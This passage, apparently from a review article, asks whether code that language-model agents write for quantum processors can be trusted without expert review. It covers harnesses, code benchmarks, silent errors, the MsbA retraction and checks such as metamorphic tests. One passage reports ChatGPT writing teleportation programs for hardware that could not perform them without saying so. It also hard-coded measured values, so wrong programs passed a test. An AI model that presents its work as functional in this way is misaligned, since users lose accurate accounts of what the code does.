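# Whether code that language models write for specialised scientific hardware can be trusted without expert review

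## The code, the machine and what it means to trust the code

A quantum processor (QPU, for quantum processing unit) is a device that computes, or simulates another physical system, by controlling quantum states. Its control code sets which pulses reach the device, how strong they are and how long they last, and what the instruments measure afterwards. For much of the field's history, people in the laboratory that built the machine wrote this code, but language models now write and run it too.

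They do so as agents, which are language models that work in a loop of writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to get from published papers and a patent to overnight runs on two cloud processors from the French company Pasqal. At MIT, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Case Study*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol calibrate a superconducting chip that nobody had measured before. Calibrating a chip means measuring and adjusting its settings until its operations do what they should. In Beijing, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, used the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 to keep a processor in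 working order for 90 days, during which the models carried out more than 850 tasks under supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

Such code can run without an error message and still measure the wrong thing. A mistake that produces a plausible but wrong result is called a silent error. Dalyac and colleagues report two failures that only a physicist's review exposed. The question is when someone who could not have done that review is justified in running the code and believing its results.

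The question is practical because people no longer need to be able to check an experiment to ask for one. Quantum Vibecoding's *Can AI support quantum computing work?* describes one user with no quantum programming experience who produced more than 100 experiments in 48 hours. The user did this by vibe coding, which means having a model write software from plain-language requests without reading the code. In *Agentic AI and the New Pace of Quantum Application Development*, Quantonation tells newcomers that they "no longer need to be fluent in every layer" of the science to begin. Quantonation is an investment firm and one of its people co-wrote the Pasqal paper, so it has an interest in that being true.

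People who know the field are warier. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of the open-source quantum community in which 715 of 917 respondents used AI for quantum tasks. Only 59% of those who rated the accuracy of AI-generated code agreed that it was accurate. When asked how they check it, 79% said they review it by hand, 60% run automated tests or other automated checks, and 5% do nothing (respondents could name several methods). Review by hand, the most common safeguard, works only if the reviewer would recognise the mistake.

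### From a request to a claim

A modest request might be to find out whether a ring of atoms, under the right laser pulse, will settle into a pattern in which every second atom is excited. In the Pasqal workflow, this request is the goal, and seven more stages separate it from a scientific statement.

The agent turns the goal into a specification, a structured file that lists the physical parameters, the constraints and the quantities to measure. A researcher can read, change or approve this file before anything runs, and any change carries through to every later stage. The agent then uses the specification to write control code in Pulser, Pasqal's open-source Python library. This code sets where the atoms sit and how the laser varies over time.

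Every program then goes through emulation before it reaches the processor. An emulator is a classical program that predicts what the processor would output, with or without its noise. Dalyac and colleagues run it once without noise, as a reference, and then with noise figures fetched live from the device. In the fuller version, forty noisy runs give a band within which the real data should fall, and the software widens that band to allow for imperfect calibration.

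To run the code, a user submits a job to a cloud queue, and the machine repeats the same sequence hundreds or thousands of times. Each repetition, or shot, destroys the quantum state. The raw data from each shot are a string of digits, one per atom, with 1 for an excited atom and 0 for one that is not.

Nobody can read a phase of matter off a pile of strings, so the next stage computes an observable, the physical quantity meant to support the claim. Here the choice matters a great deal. Suppose the agent computes the average share of excited atoms and gets one half. A perfect alternating pattern gives one half. So does a coin flip at every site. A better observable compares pairs of atoms at a distance *r*:

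$$G(r) = \overline{n_i\,n_{i+r}} - \overline{n_i}\;\overline{n_{i+r}}$$

where *n* is the digit for each atom and a bar means an average over shots (and, in practice, over all positions *i*). If the ring settles into either of its two alternating patterns equally often, neighbours are never excited together, so G(1) = 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, while G(2) = 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4. For coin flips both are zero. Both observables come from the same data through equally correct code, and only one of them can tell order from chance.

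The last step is the claim, for instance that the atoms have entered an ordered phase. To support it, researchers need to argue that noise, the small size of the ring or a mistake in the analysis could not have produced the same numbers.

Mistakes tend to be harder to detect the earlier they occur. If the specification contains the wrong pulse, the emulator will correctly predict that pulse's outcome, the hardware results will match the prediction, and the match will look like confirmation.

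### What the agent is connected to

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two common examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness works. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final message.

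In laboratory work, the model therefore learns about the experiment only through what its tools return. An error message shows that something needs fixing, but a wrong number that looks plausible does not. The model also decides when the job is finished. Nothing in the loop itself checks whether the answer is right, so any check has to come from the tools, the instructions or a person.

Laboratories supply much of this through "skills", written procedures that the agent consults for a given task. Yankelevich and colleagues' skills each contain template code, the calibrations that must come first, the usual physical reasons for failure, and example plots of good and bad measurements. Guo and colleagues disabled the harness's built-in memory and keep lasting knowledge in the skill documents instead. An experimentalist reviews every revision to these documents before the agent uses it.

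Agents often connect to instruments through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard for calling outside tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). The MCP specification distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (the program that offers the tools). A server for a quantum processor might offer one tool that submits a circuit and another that fetches the result. The MIT group used its own simple server to give the agent a Jupyter notebook, an interactive page for running code, and through it access to the laboratory's control software.

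MCP standardises how requests are sent but doesn't check whether they make physical sense, and the harness may not offer much protection either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only Codex's own command-line tool; tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A laboratory that connects a laser through MCP therefore has to build its own limits for the laser.

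### The three controls of a neutral-atom processor

Neutral-atom machines hold single atoms, often rubidium, in focused laser beams a few micrometres apart. Each atom serves as a qubit whose two states are its ground state and a Rydberg state, in which the outermost electron orbits so far out that the atom interacts strongly with its neighbours. In the mode that Dalyac and colleagues used, a program controls three things, typically for all atoms at once. The limits below are those of FC1, Pasqal's processor in Sherbrooke, Canada.

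| Control | What it sets | Unit | Limit on FC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom positions | how strongly each pair interacts | µm | at least 5 µm apart |
| Rabi frequency Ω | how fast the laser drives atoms between the two states | rad/µs | Ω/2π up to 2 MHz |
| Detuning δ | how far the laser lies from the atoms' resonance | rad/µs | δ/2π from −10 to +10 MHz |

A whole sequence on FC1 may last at most 6 µs. Limits like this differ between devices and change with upgrades, so the agent fetches the current ones before planning.

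The three controls enter the Hamiltonian, the expression for the system's energy that determines how it evolves:

$$\frac{H(t)}{\hbar} = \frac{\Omega(t)}{2}\sum_i \sigma^x_i - \delta(t)\sum_i n_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{C_6}{r_{ij}^6}\, n_i n_j$$

The first term swaps each atom between its two states. The second lowers the energy of an excited atom when δ is positive and raises it when δ is negative. The third adds an energy penalty for every pair of excited atoms, which falls with the sixth power of the distance *r* between them (C₆ is a constant of the chosen Rydberg state). The program produces an alternating pattern by ramping δ from negative to positive, so that the second term favours excitation while the third keeps neighbours from being excited together.

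Because the penalty falls with the sixth power of the distance between atoms, small errors in spacing change it a lot. Calculated from the figures that Dalyac and colleagues give, it is about 8.8 MHz at 5 µm, more than four times the strongest drive. At 5.5 µm it is 44% lower, and at 10 µm it is 64 times weaker. Units are another source of error. A Rabi frequency of 2 MHz is 12.6 rad/µs, because a full cycle is 2π radians. A program that enters 2 instead of 12.6 drives the atoms at less than a sixth of the intended strength. The value is well within the device's limits, so a limit check would not catch the mistake.

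Superconducting processors use circuits on a chip as qubits, cool them to thousandths of a degree above absolute zero and control them with microwave pulses. Fabrication makes each circuit slightly different, so the code must first find each qubit's frequency and the pulse strength it needs.

Trapped-ion processors hold charged atoms in place with electric fields and manipulate them mainly with lasers, which the code must coordinate to within a fraction of a microsecond. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent at Duke University that wrote such code from scratch for ARTIQ, a control system for this kind of experiment, and used it to compensate the magnetic field around real ions.

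### Four things "trust" can mean

Someone who asks whether the code can be trusted may be asking any of four questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

1. Does the code run? It finishes without an error and the machine accepts the job. Anyone can see whether this holds.
2. Does the code do what the specification says? The right pulse reaches the right qubit, and the analysis reads the digits in the right order. Checking this takes a test, an emulator or a careful reader.
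3. Can the code harm the device? The safest arrangement does not depend on the model's good behaviour: in Beijing, the mirror-control software caps each step of the beam-steering mirrors at 2 volts, whatever the agent requests.
4. Does the output support the scientific claim? This depends on the observable, the noise and the rival explanations, and it is where Dalyac and colleagues found expert judgement hardest to replace.

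The second question, whether the code does what was asked, came up repeatedly in Quantum Vibecoding's *Methodology*. In one simulation of a molecule, the agent put an operation on the wrong qubit, and the energy was wrong by 1,400 kilocalories per mole, an error large enough for an outsider to notice. A mistake in the order of the output digits was harder to notice, because reading them backwards gives wrong energies that look plausible. The user found it by asking which digit belonged to which qubit.

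The fourth can fail even when the others hold. In the ring example, code that computes the share of excited atoms may run perfectly, match its specification and pose no danger to the machine, yet its output contains no information about the pattern. Better programming would not help, because the person or agent chose the wrong thing to measure.

### Why rare hardware is harder than ordinary software

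Language models learn programming from public code, and little of it is written for specialised scientific hardware. Li and colleagues counted the public files that import each of nine quantum libraries and eight established scientific ones. The median was 6,864 files for the quantum libraries and about 1.6 million for the established ones, 235 times as many. The code for one laboratory's own instruments may have no public examples at all.

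The libraries also change. Between 34% and 72% of the quantum libraries' 2021 interfaces still load in current releases, compared with 46% to 86% for the established libraries. These ranges overlap, so instability is not unique to quantum software. Agents can also look up current documentation, which partly weakens both points. Still, a version mismatch can produce wrong results without stopping the program. When an older release of Amazon's Braket library converted programs from IBM's Qiskit, it dropped "barriers", markers that keep a compiler from rearranging a circuit, and benchmark scores came out too high.

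Documentation helps less with drift. Yankelevich and colleagues describe qubits whose properties change over time and microscopic defects that appear spontaneously, so a measurement that worked one day may fail the next even though the code is the same. Such changes are normal for a quantum processor, though they would count as a fault in a web server.

Trial and error, the agent's great strength in ordinary programming, is also harder on specialised hardware. On the MIT chip a single measurement takes from a few seconds to tens of minutes, and the measurements run one after another, so adding more agents does not speed up the search. On a commercial cloud machine each retry may cost money. Most of what experienced people know about failed measurements is unpublished, since papers show the final successes.

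Quantum code can also be hard to test because the correct result may be unknown. A programmer who writes a sorting function can check that the list is sorted, but exact simulation of a general quantum circuit becomes impractical beyond a few tens of qubits, and the experiments most worth running are often those whose outcome nobody can compute. Some checks still work without a known answer, but they take more thought than comparing two numbers.

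### Experts make mistakes too

Code written by human experts isn't fully reliable either. Li and colleagues cite a bug in Qiskit Aer, a widely used simulator that specialists maintain. Two of its methods returned correct samples at 64 qubits and incorrect ones at 65, with no error message. Tests on small circuits cannot catch such a bug, and most tests use small circuits. Li and colleagues extracted 13,109 qubit counts from test code across three major frameworks and found a median of two, with 98.9% at twenty or fewer.

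The fair comparison for an agent is therefore an expert doing the same job under ordinary conditions, with deadlines and imperfect tests. Researchers mostly haven't made that comparison. Guo and colleagues say their deployment was not a controlled comparison with conventional operation. Yankelevich and colleagues report how long experienced researchers take (about a day for a set of fixed-frequency qubits, about a week for tunable ones) but not their error rate. Dalyac and colleagues describe their agent's errors but don't count the errors a physicist would have made by hand.

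An agent's failure rate alone cannot show that it is worse than the people it replaces. But the comparison has to include checking the code as well as writing it. A physicist who writes a faulty program also has the knowledge that may expose the fault later, when a plot looks odd. If an agent replaces the physicist, that check is lost unless another part of the process provides it.

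## Getting a program that runs

An agent's code first has to use the instrument's software library correctly. Outsiders are most likely to notice errors at this stage, because many of these errors stop the program. Researchers have mostly measured them with benchmarks that run on simulators, and in most of these tests the model answers in one go, without the tools an agent would have.

### How a code benchmark works

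A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks, each with a reference solution and tests that the model doesn't see. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) builds one from 350 exercises that Microsoft wrote to teach quantum programming. An early task describes a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and asks for code that swaps a and b. The model gets the function's name and arguments and has to write the body, which can be a single line. Software then extracts the code from the reply, checks its syntax and runs it in an isolated process with a 30-second limit. The tests compare the simulated result with the expected one.

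GPT-5.5 did best of the 16 models, passing 83.1% of tasks. The models did much better on textbook algorithms than on problems they had to translate into quantum form themselves. Together, they passed 82.1% of attempts at Simon's algorithm, a standard classroom example, but 34.4% of attempts to solve logic problems with Grover's search algorithm. They passed only 40.3% of attempts on measurements, even though the course teaches them near the start.

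Creating the benchmark was also a small test of unreviewed code. Claude Code and an IBM coding assistant first translated the exercises from Microsoft's language into Qiskit, IBM's library. Cruz-Benito and Faro then read every task and had to substantially revise about 30% of them, mostly where the two languages treat measurement and spare qubits differently.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers often collect several answers and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model gives n answers to a task and c of them are correct, then

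$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If two of five answers are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. Only one of the ten ways to draw three answers from the five contains no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

The 90% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right. A benchmark has tests for this, but a person running a new experiment often doesn't, so pass@1 is the relevant measure for code that nobody will review.

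### The same tasks in three libraries

A model may score low because it doesn't understand the quantum problem or because it doesn't know the library. Slim, Hamieh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *QuanBench+* by setting the same 42 tasks in three libraries: Qiskit, Google's Cirq and Xanadu's PennyLane. Thirty-one of the tasks involve algorithms, six involve preparing a given quantum state and five involve breaking an operation into simpler ones. The researchers tested twelve models, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, have since been superseded.

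Quantum programs often give random results, so many of the tests have to compare distributions. Slim and colleagues use a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference program gives outcome i with probability pᵢ, and the model's program gives it with probability qᵢ, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i - \log q_i)$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree, and a program passes if it stays below 0.05. To set this limit, they ran each reference program 1,000 times and found that the divergence due to chance alone stayed below 0.048 in 99.7% of cases. The limit is fairly generous. With natural logarithms, a program that returns two outcomes 65% and 35% of the time, when the correct split is 50/50, scores 0.047 and passes. They left out process fidelity, which compares two circuits as whole operations, because it can reject circuits that solve the task.

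Each model made one attempt per task. In a second setting, it could then revise a failed program up to five times. The table gives the share of tasks passed at the first attempt and after these revisions, rounded to whole percentages. The averages cover all twelve models.

| Model | Qiskit | Cirq | PennyLane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% → 74% | 55% → 76% | 40% → 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57% → 83% | 52% → 74% | 43% → 67% |
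| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% → 57% | 36% → 60% | 26% → 48% |
| GLM-4.7 | 43% → 69% | 38% → 62% | 24% → 64% |
| Average of all twelve | 43% → 60% | 35% → 53% | 28% → 48% |

The tasks and the models are the same in every column, so the differences come from the libraries. Slim and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on what they have memorised about each library, and GLM-4.7's scores support this. GLM-4.7 passed 24% of the PennyLane tasks at first and 64% after repair, which is close to its repaired score in Qiskit. It could evidently solve many of the problems but couldn't write the solutions in PennyLane at the first attempt.

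Some libraries are also harder to use than others, which may explain part of the gap. Slim and colleagues ran Qiskit in version 0.46.0, an old release with years of examples on the web, and the other two libraries in much more recent versions. This may have raised Qiskit's scores, though that too would be an effect of memorised code. On a laboratory's own control software, which a model may never have seen, scores would probably be lower than even those for PennyLane.

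The scores after repair overstate what an agent in a laboratory could achieve. When a program crashed, the model received the error message. When a program ran but gave a wrong answer, the model got it back with a request for a correction. An agent in a laboratory also gets error messages, but it often isn't told when an answer is wrong.

Even with both kinds of help, repair worked much better on visible mistakes. Failures from bad syntax or from methods and gates that don't exist fell by more than three quarters, while the number of wrong answers fell by only about a fifth (calculated from the figures in *QuanBench+*). Some of the crashes presumably turned into wrong answers. Wrong answers made up 46.7% of failures before repair and 53.4% of those that remained afterwards.

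### Newer models, and tests that are wrong

The newest models tested on such tasks do far better, at least in Qiskit. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra passed 98.7% of the 151 short tasks in Qiskit HumanEval at the first attempt. It passed 63.8% of the hard version of the same set.

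In the matched pair that Seefried and colleagues print, the two versions have the same task and test, but the hard prompt omits the import line and the outline of the function. Cruz-Benito and Faro describe the whole hard version this way. The 35-point drop therefore seems to come largely from having to recall how the library is organised, not from harder quantum computing. An agent could probably recover a good part of those points by running the program, reading the import error and trying again.

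The drop also varies by type of task. In the hard version, Astra passed 85.7% of the tasks on preparing and analysing states but 44.8% of those on backends and runtime, the part of the library that connects a program to a machine.

Seefried and colleagues also wrote 96 longer tasks on six topics, two of which are close to the experiments on neutral atoms. One uses the repulsion between excited atoms to solve a problem about graphs. Fable 5.1 passed 82.4% of these tasks and Astra passed 40.0%. The other covers simulating many interacting particles and their phase transitions, and no model passed more than 32% of its tasks. The figures are rough because each topic has only 15 to 17 tasks, but a near-perfect score on short Qiskit exercises clearly doesn't carry over to this kind of work.

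Faults in the benchmarks can make scores too low or too high. In one of the new topics, the tests checked quantities that the prompts didn't mention, and Astra scored 0%. When Seefried and colleagues removed those checks and regraded the same programs, it scored 94.1%. They also found a fault in the 117-task edition of QuanBench, the benchmark from which *QuanBench+* takes its tasks. That edition's current test scripts define tests but never run them, so a wrong program can pass. One recorded pass was a circuit by Claude Opus 4.6 that didn't perform the requested operation. Slim and colleagues graded programs by comparing outputs in their own test setup, so their scores may not have this fault.

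A test can also run properly and still check too little. One QuanBench task is to prepare an equal superposition of the states 011 and 100 with a minus sign between them. A program that produces a plus sign instead gives the same measurement frequencies, so it would pass a test that only counts outcomes.

### Contest entrants as a yardstick

*QCoder Benchmark* (Mikuriya, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human programmers on 58 Qiskit problems. Its software checked each program for crashes, then for forbidden operations, then for circuits with too many steps, and finally for a wrong final state. The best model, OpenAI's o3, which has long been superseded, solved 65.52% of the problems at the first attempt, while the humans averaged 39.98%. In 18.97% of cases, o3's program passed every other check but produced the wrong final state, compared with 24.69% for human code.

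The human code came from programming contests on QCoder, a Japanese website for learning quantum programming, with about 30 final submissions per problem. Nothing suggests that the entrants were experts, so the comparison shows that o3 did better than people who enter contests on a teaching site, but it doesn't measure how often a working physicist makes errors. The percentages for human code also add up to 102%, so they can't be exact shares of one total.

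None of o3's programs crashed. Converted into counts, its results show that 49 of the 58 programs met every formal requirement, but 11 of those 49 were wrong. If someone had accepted every program that met the requirements, more than a fifth of the programs they accepted would have been wrong.

Seefried and colleagues later tested newer models on a 67-problem version, where Fable 5.1 scored 43.0% and Astra scored 32.8%. A language model did the grading instead of a simulator, and the procedure differed in other ways too, so these scores aren't evidence that models got worse.

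### When the library has moved on

In *Programming Quantum Computers with Large Language Models*, Henderson, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 some months after Qiskit 1.0 came out in 2024. They asked ChatGPT for two standard programs, one that entangles two qubits and one that teleports a quantum state. They requested each program for Qiskit and for Strawberry Fields, a library for Xanadu's processors, which compute with light, with one version for a simulator and one for a real machine. They repeated every request in five separate chats.

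All five entangling programs worked on the Qiskit simulator, but no program ran on IBM's hardware. The circuits written for the hardware were mostly correct, but every program used the same obsolete method to connect to the machine. The error message was too general for ChatGPT to find the cause, and it responded with small changes and long lists of possible explanations.

ChatGPT made more fundamental mistakes with Xanadu's Strawberry Fields. Xanadu's processor uses continuous properties of light, whereas IBM's uses two-state qubits, but ChatGPT kept trying to build the two-qubit circuit that is common on the web. It wrote one correct entangling program for the simulator and one for the hardware, and no correct teleportation program for either. ChatGPT never pointed out that the hardware couldn't perform teleportation at the time, and wrote teleportation programs for it anyway.

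A reasonable test of a teleportation program is to undo the original preparation at the receiving end and check whether the result is zero. Five of the Strawberry Fields programs passed this test although their logic was wrong, for example because ChatGPT had hard-coded measured values as zero. Henderson and colleagues noticed the errors because they also compared each circuit with a known correct one.

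The failed connection to IBM's hardware came from a change in the library, and such changes are frequent. Li and colleagues counted how often projects announce that part of a library will be removed. Qiskit makes about 57 such announcements a year and PennyLane 24, compared with 11 for NumPy and 7 for SciPy, two standard scientific libraries. Some projects announce changes more carefully than others, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often each library changes.

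A prompt that names a version can still make results worse. When Cruz-Benito and Faro tried a detailed prompt that prescribed certain imports and "Qiskit (version 1.0+)", the average score fell to 50.8%, from 55.4% with the default prompt. They suspect that the version number pushed some models towards import lines that current releases no longer accept.

Most such errors stop the program, so they are annoying but fairly safe. The dangerous ones are silent, as when the old Braket release dropped barriers. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the version of every library and giving the agent the documentation for those versions, along with examples that run. They also advise writing small tests for the assumptions that an upgrade could break, such as whether barriers survive a conversion or whether qubits keep their order. The test for order should use an asymmetric state, because a pair of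 qubits that gives 00 or 11 looks the same in either order.

### Giving the model the documentation

In documentation retrieval, software searches a library's manual and source code for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. In *QiboAgent*, Esposito, Papaluca and Carrazza (2026) tested how much this helps with Qibo, a much less common quantum library. They posed about 50 programming questions, ran the resulting code and compared its numerical output with answers computed in advance.

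They tried two search methods. The first splits the material into pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the pieces closest in meaning to the question. This can miss exact names, which matter a great deal in code. The second, a hybrid method, gives equal weight to meaning and keyword matches, and splits the source code along its structure so that each function stays in one piece.

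Every model did best with hybrid retrieval. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single large graphics card, scored highest, at 90.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57% through Google's web interface and 80% with hybrid retrieval. Esposito and colleagues changed the search method and how they split the code at the same time, so their results don't show which change helped more.

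They also counted invented functions and modules, using the errors that Python raises when a program calls something that doesn't exist. Retrieval made these errors considerably less common. An agent can often fix such errors by running its code, so retrieval saves it some attempts, but retrieval also raised the scores for correct output. Even with the right documentation, about one answer in ten was still wrong in the best case.

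Retrieval does not compensate for a weak model either. Seefried and colleagues included Quantum RAG, which combines retrieval with a model for quantum code. It passed 41.3% of the standard Qiskit tasks and 8.5% of the hard ones.

### Leaving the syntax to ordinary software

Particle physicists have the same problem with specialised programs. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether software that simulates particle collisions could use a model's first response, written without tools. The test set 28 tasks for 42 deployments (a deployment is a model on a particular server), many of them running small or older models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed the most tasks, 20 of 28.

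The main experiment compared two ways of making the same five requests. In the first, the model wrote the input file in the program's own syntax. In the second, it filled in named fields, such as the particles and the energy of each beam, and ordinary software turned these into the input file. Writing the file directly led to 21 passes in 210 attempts, compared with 159 when the model filled in fields.

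Part of the difference comes from unequal grading. Chat models often put markers around code, and the graders removed these from the fields but rejected input files that had them. Singh and Vempati checked this on stored answers from 17 deployments, and fields kept a large advantage when both methods were graded the same way. With lenient grading, direct writing passed 11 of 85 and fields passed 72. With strict grading, direct writing passed 2 and fields passed 20.

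Of 306 failed files from all eight direct-writing tasks, 302 contained an error of syntax, format or convention. For instance, models wrote "tbar" or "anti-t" for the antiparticle of the top quark, but the correct name in MadGraph, the program that generates the collisions, is "t~". Only four files were wrong in their physics alone, but at least 41 contained a definite error of content, or 187 if missing information is counted.

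Such an error of content may not stop the program from running. If a model enters the total collision energy where the program expects the energy of one beam, the simulation runs normally at the wrong energy. Fields make this mistake easier to notice, since a line labelled "beam energy" is easier to read than a whole input file, but the model can still enter the wrong number.

Singh and Vempati report that, in a related system, four locally run models passed 2 of 61 cases when they wrote the input directly and 8 when they filled in fields. The count rose to 52 when ordinary software also checked the result and took explicit values directly from the user's request. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving less to the model. Pasqal's specification file also leaves somewhat less to the model, though the agent still writes the control code itself.

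Singh and Vempati didn't run the files that passed. One of the five requests was for a Higgs boson and a jet of particles, and 35 of the 42 deployments passed it with fields. In the related system's standard setup, that request gives the simulation nothing to calculate at the basic level of the theory, so a file can pass every check and still produce no simulation.

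## Checking a result when the right answer is unknown

Programmers usually check whether a program's output is correct by comparing it with an expected answer, but for research code that answer is often unknown. In software engineering, an oracle is any way to tell whether an output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem.

Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and found several reasons why scientific code lacks an oracle, which is a way to tell whether its output is correct. The output may be too complex to predict by hand, or the model may allow more than one reasonable answer, so that only an expert can judge it. Even with a reference value, someone has to decide how large a difference to accept, and rounding errors can hide a real fault. Scientists also tend to test the code and the theory together, and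 some thought their physics needed changing but later found a small fault in the program.

### A protein in the mirror

Silent errors in scientific code did serious damage long before language models wrote any. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE, which carry substances across the cell membrane. The structures were wrong because of a small mistake in a program the group used only in-house. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from *Science* (*Retraction*, 2006), and two more retractions followed in other journals. By then the five papers had been cited 729 times (Gawrylewski, *Retractions unsettle structural bio*).

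The group used X-ray crystallography, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots and researchers work out the positions of the atoms from the spots. The brightness of the spots alone isn't enough for this, so the group soaked heavy atoms into the crystals. Heavy atoms create small differences between pairs of spots that would otherwise be equally bright. While converting the data, the program swapped the spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference but left its size unchanged.

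The rest of the analysis then hid the mistake. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that two mirror-image arrangements of the heavy atoms always fit the data equally well, and normally only the correct one leads to a readable map of the protein. With the signs reversed, the wrong arrangement leads to a readable map, which shows the protein's mirror image. Jeffrey deliberately reversed the signs in data from two other proteins and repeated the standard analysis. The quality statistics were almost identical for the right and the wrong data.

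The first MsbA map was too blurred to expose the error. A sharp map would have done so, because natural amino acids don't fit into a mirror image. The finished model also did poorly at predicting data that the group had held back from the fit, which was a warning sign. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which improved the predictions. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his team "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when another group published a sharper structure of a related protein.

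The four later papers didn't provide an independent check, because the group used the same program and used the earlier structures to guide its interpretation of the new maps. Jeffrey recommends using widely shared, well-tested programs. An agent that writes new analysis code for each experiment goes against this advice, because nobody else has used that code.

### Six checks on one wrong pulse

Suppose a user asks for a laser pulse that drives a single atom at a Rabi frequency of 1 MHz for 0.5 µs, exactly on resonance. The chance of finding the atom excited afterwards is

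$$P = \sin^2\left(\frac{\Omega t}{2}\right)$$

A frequency of 1 MHz is 2π rad/µs, so Ωt/2 is π/2 and P is 100%. If the agent doesn't convert the unit and enters 1 instead of 2π, Ωt/2 is 0.25 and P is about 6%. The program still runs, and someone who didn't know what to expect could mistake the 6% for a property of the atom.

The most direct check is a **classical reference solver**, a conventional program that computes the answer for a case small enough to solve exactly. For one atom, the formula above is enough. It predicts 100%, which exposes the error, provided the person or agent running the check takes the frequency from the original request. If the agent copies the frequency from its own program, the reference also gives 6% and seems to confirm the result. Small cases also miss faults that appear only in large ones, such as the Qiskit Aer bug that began at 65 qubits.

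**Limiting cases** are settings for which the answer is obvious. With the laser off, for example, the atom must stay in its ground state. The faulty program passes this check because any frequency multiplied by a duration of zero is zero. A **conserved quantity** stays constant under the laws of physics, as total probability does. The faulty program passes this check too, since its results of 6% excited and 94% not excited add up to 100%. Checking a conserved quantity can expose a broken simulation but not a wrong pulse, because a wrong pulse obeys the same laws as the right one.

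**Metamorphic tests** check a program without a known answer by changing the input in a way that must either change the output predictably or leave it the same. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In one case, a faulty program returns a length of 34 for the route from c to a. That length would be hard to verify in a large network, but if every link works in both directions, the route from a to c must be equally long, so running the program from a to c exposes the fault. Swapping two equations in a system must not change the solution. In the ring of atoms, shifting all the labels by one place must not change the correlation G(r).

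*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) points out that these tests miss an error if the first output is wrong and the later ones still fit the expected relation. The unit error is an example. Doubling the drive and halving the duration must leave P unchanged, and both programs pass this test, with P staying at 100% in the correct one and 6% in the faulty one. A better test is to lengthen the pulse by one full cycle, which is 1 µs at 1 MHz. P should again stay the same, but in the faulty program it jumps from 6% to 46%. Both tests are easy to run, but choosing the second requires some knowledge of physics. The ocean-model paper also notes that finding good relations takes experienced experts and a lot of time.

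A **second independent implementation** reveals the error if its author starts from the request and converts the unit correctly. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Kanewala and Bieman cite a study of several programs for geoscientists whose results all looked reasonable but differed in essential ways. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both authors may have made the same mistake. It is particularly weak when the same model wrote both programs, because a model can repeat a mistake. ChatGPT, for example, repeatedly used the same obsolete method to connect to IBM's hardware.

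The last check is **reading the source code**. A reader who knows that the library expects rad/µs will immediately see that the 1 is wrong, but to anyone else it looks like a correct copy of the 1 MHz in the request.

| Check | Correct program | Program with the unit error | Finds the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, frequency taken from the request | 100%, expected 100% | 6%, expected 100% | Yes |
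| Formula, frequency copied from the program | 100%, expected 100% | 6%, expected 6% | No |
| Laser off | 0% | 0% | No |
| Probabilities add up to 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double the drive, halve the duration | 100% → 100% | 6% → 6% | No |
| Make the pulse 1 µs longer | 100% → 100% | 6% → 46% | Yes |
| Second program written from the request | Results agree | Results differ | Yes, unless it repeats the mistake |
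| Reading the source | Shows 2π | Shows 1 | Yes, if the reader knows the unit |

The checks that find the error all use information from outside the program, either the intended frequency or the library's unit. The other checks test only whether the program is consistent with itself, and it can pass them and still be wrong. The statistics for Chang's proteins had the same weakness.

### Comparing whole operations

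When researchers already have a correct circuit, they can compare a generated one with it directly. Guo, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *QuanBench*, did this for 44 Qiskit tasks. A circuit without measurements corresponds to a matrix U, which describes what the circuit does to every possible input. For n qubits, with d = 2ⁿ, the process fidelity between the reference and the generated circuit is

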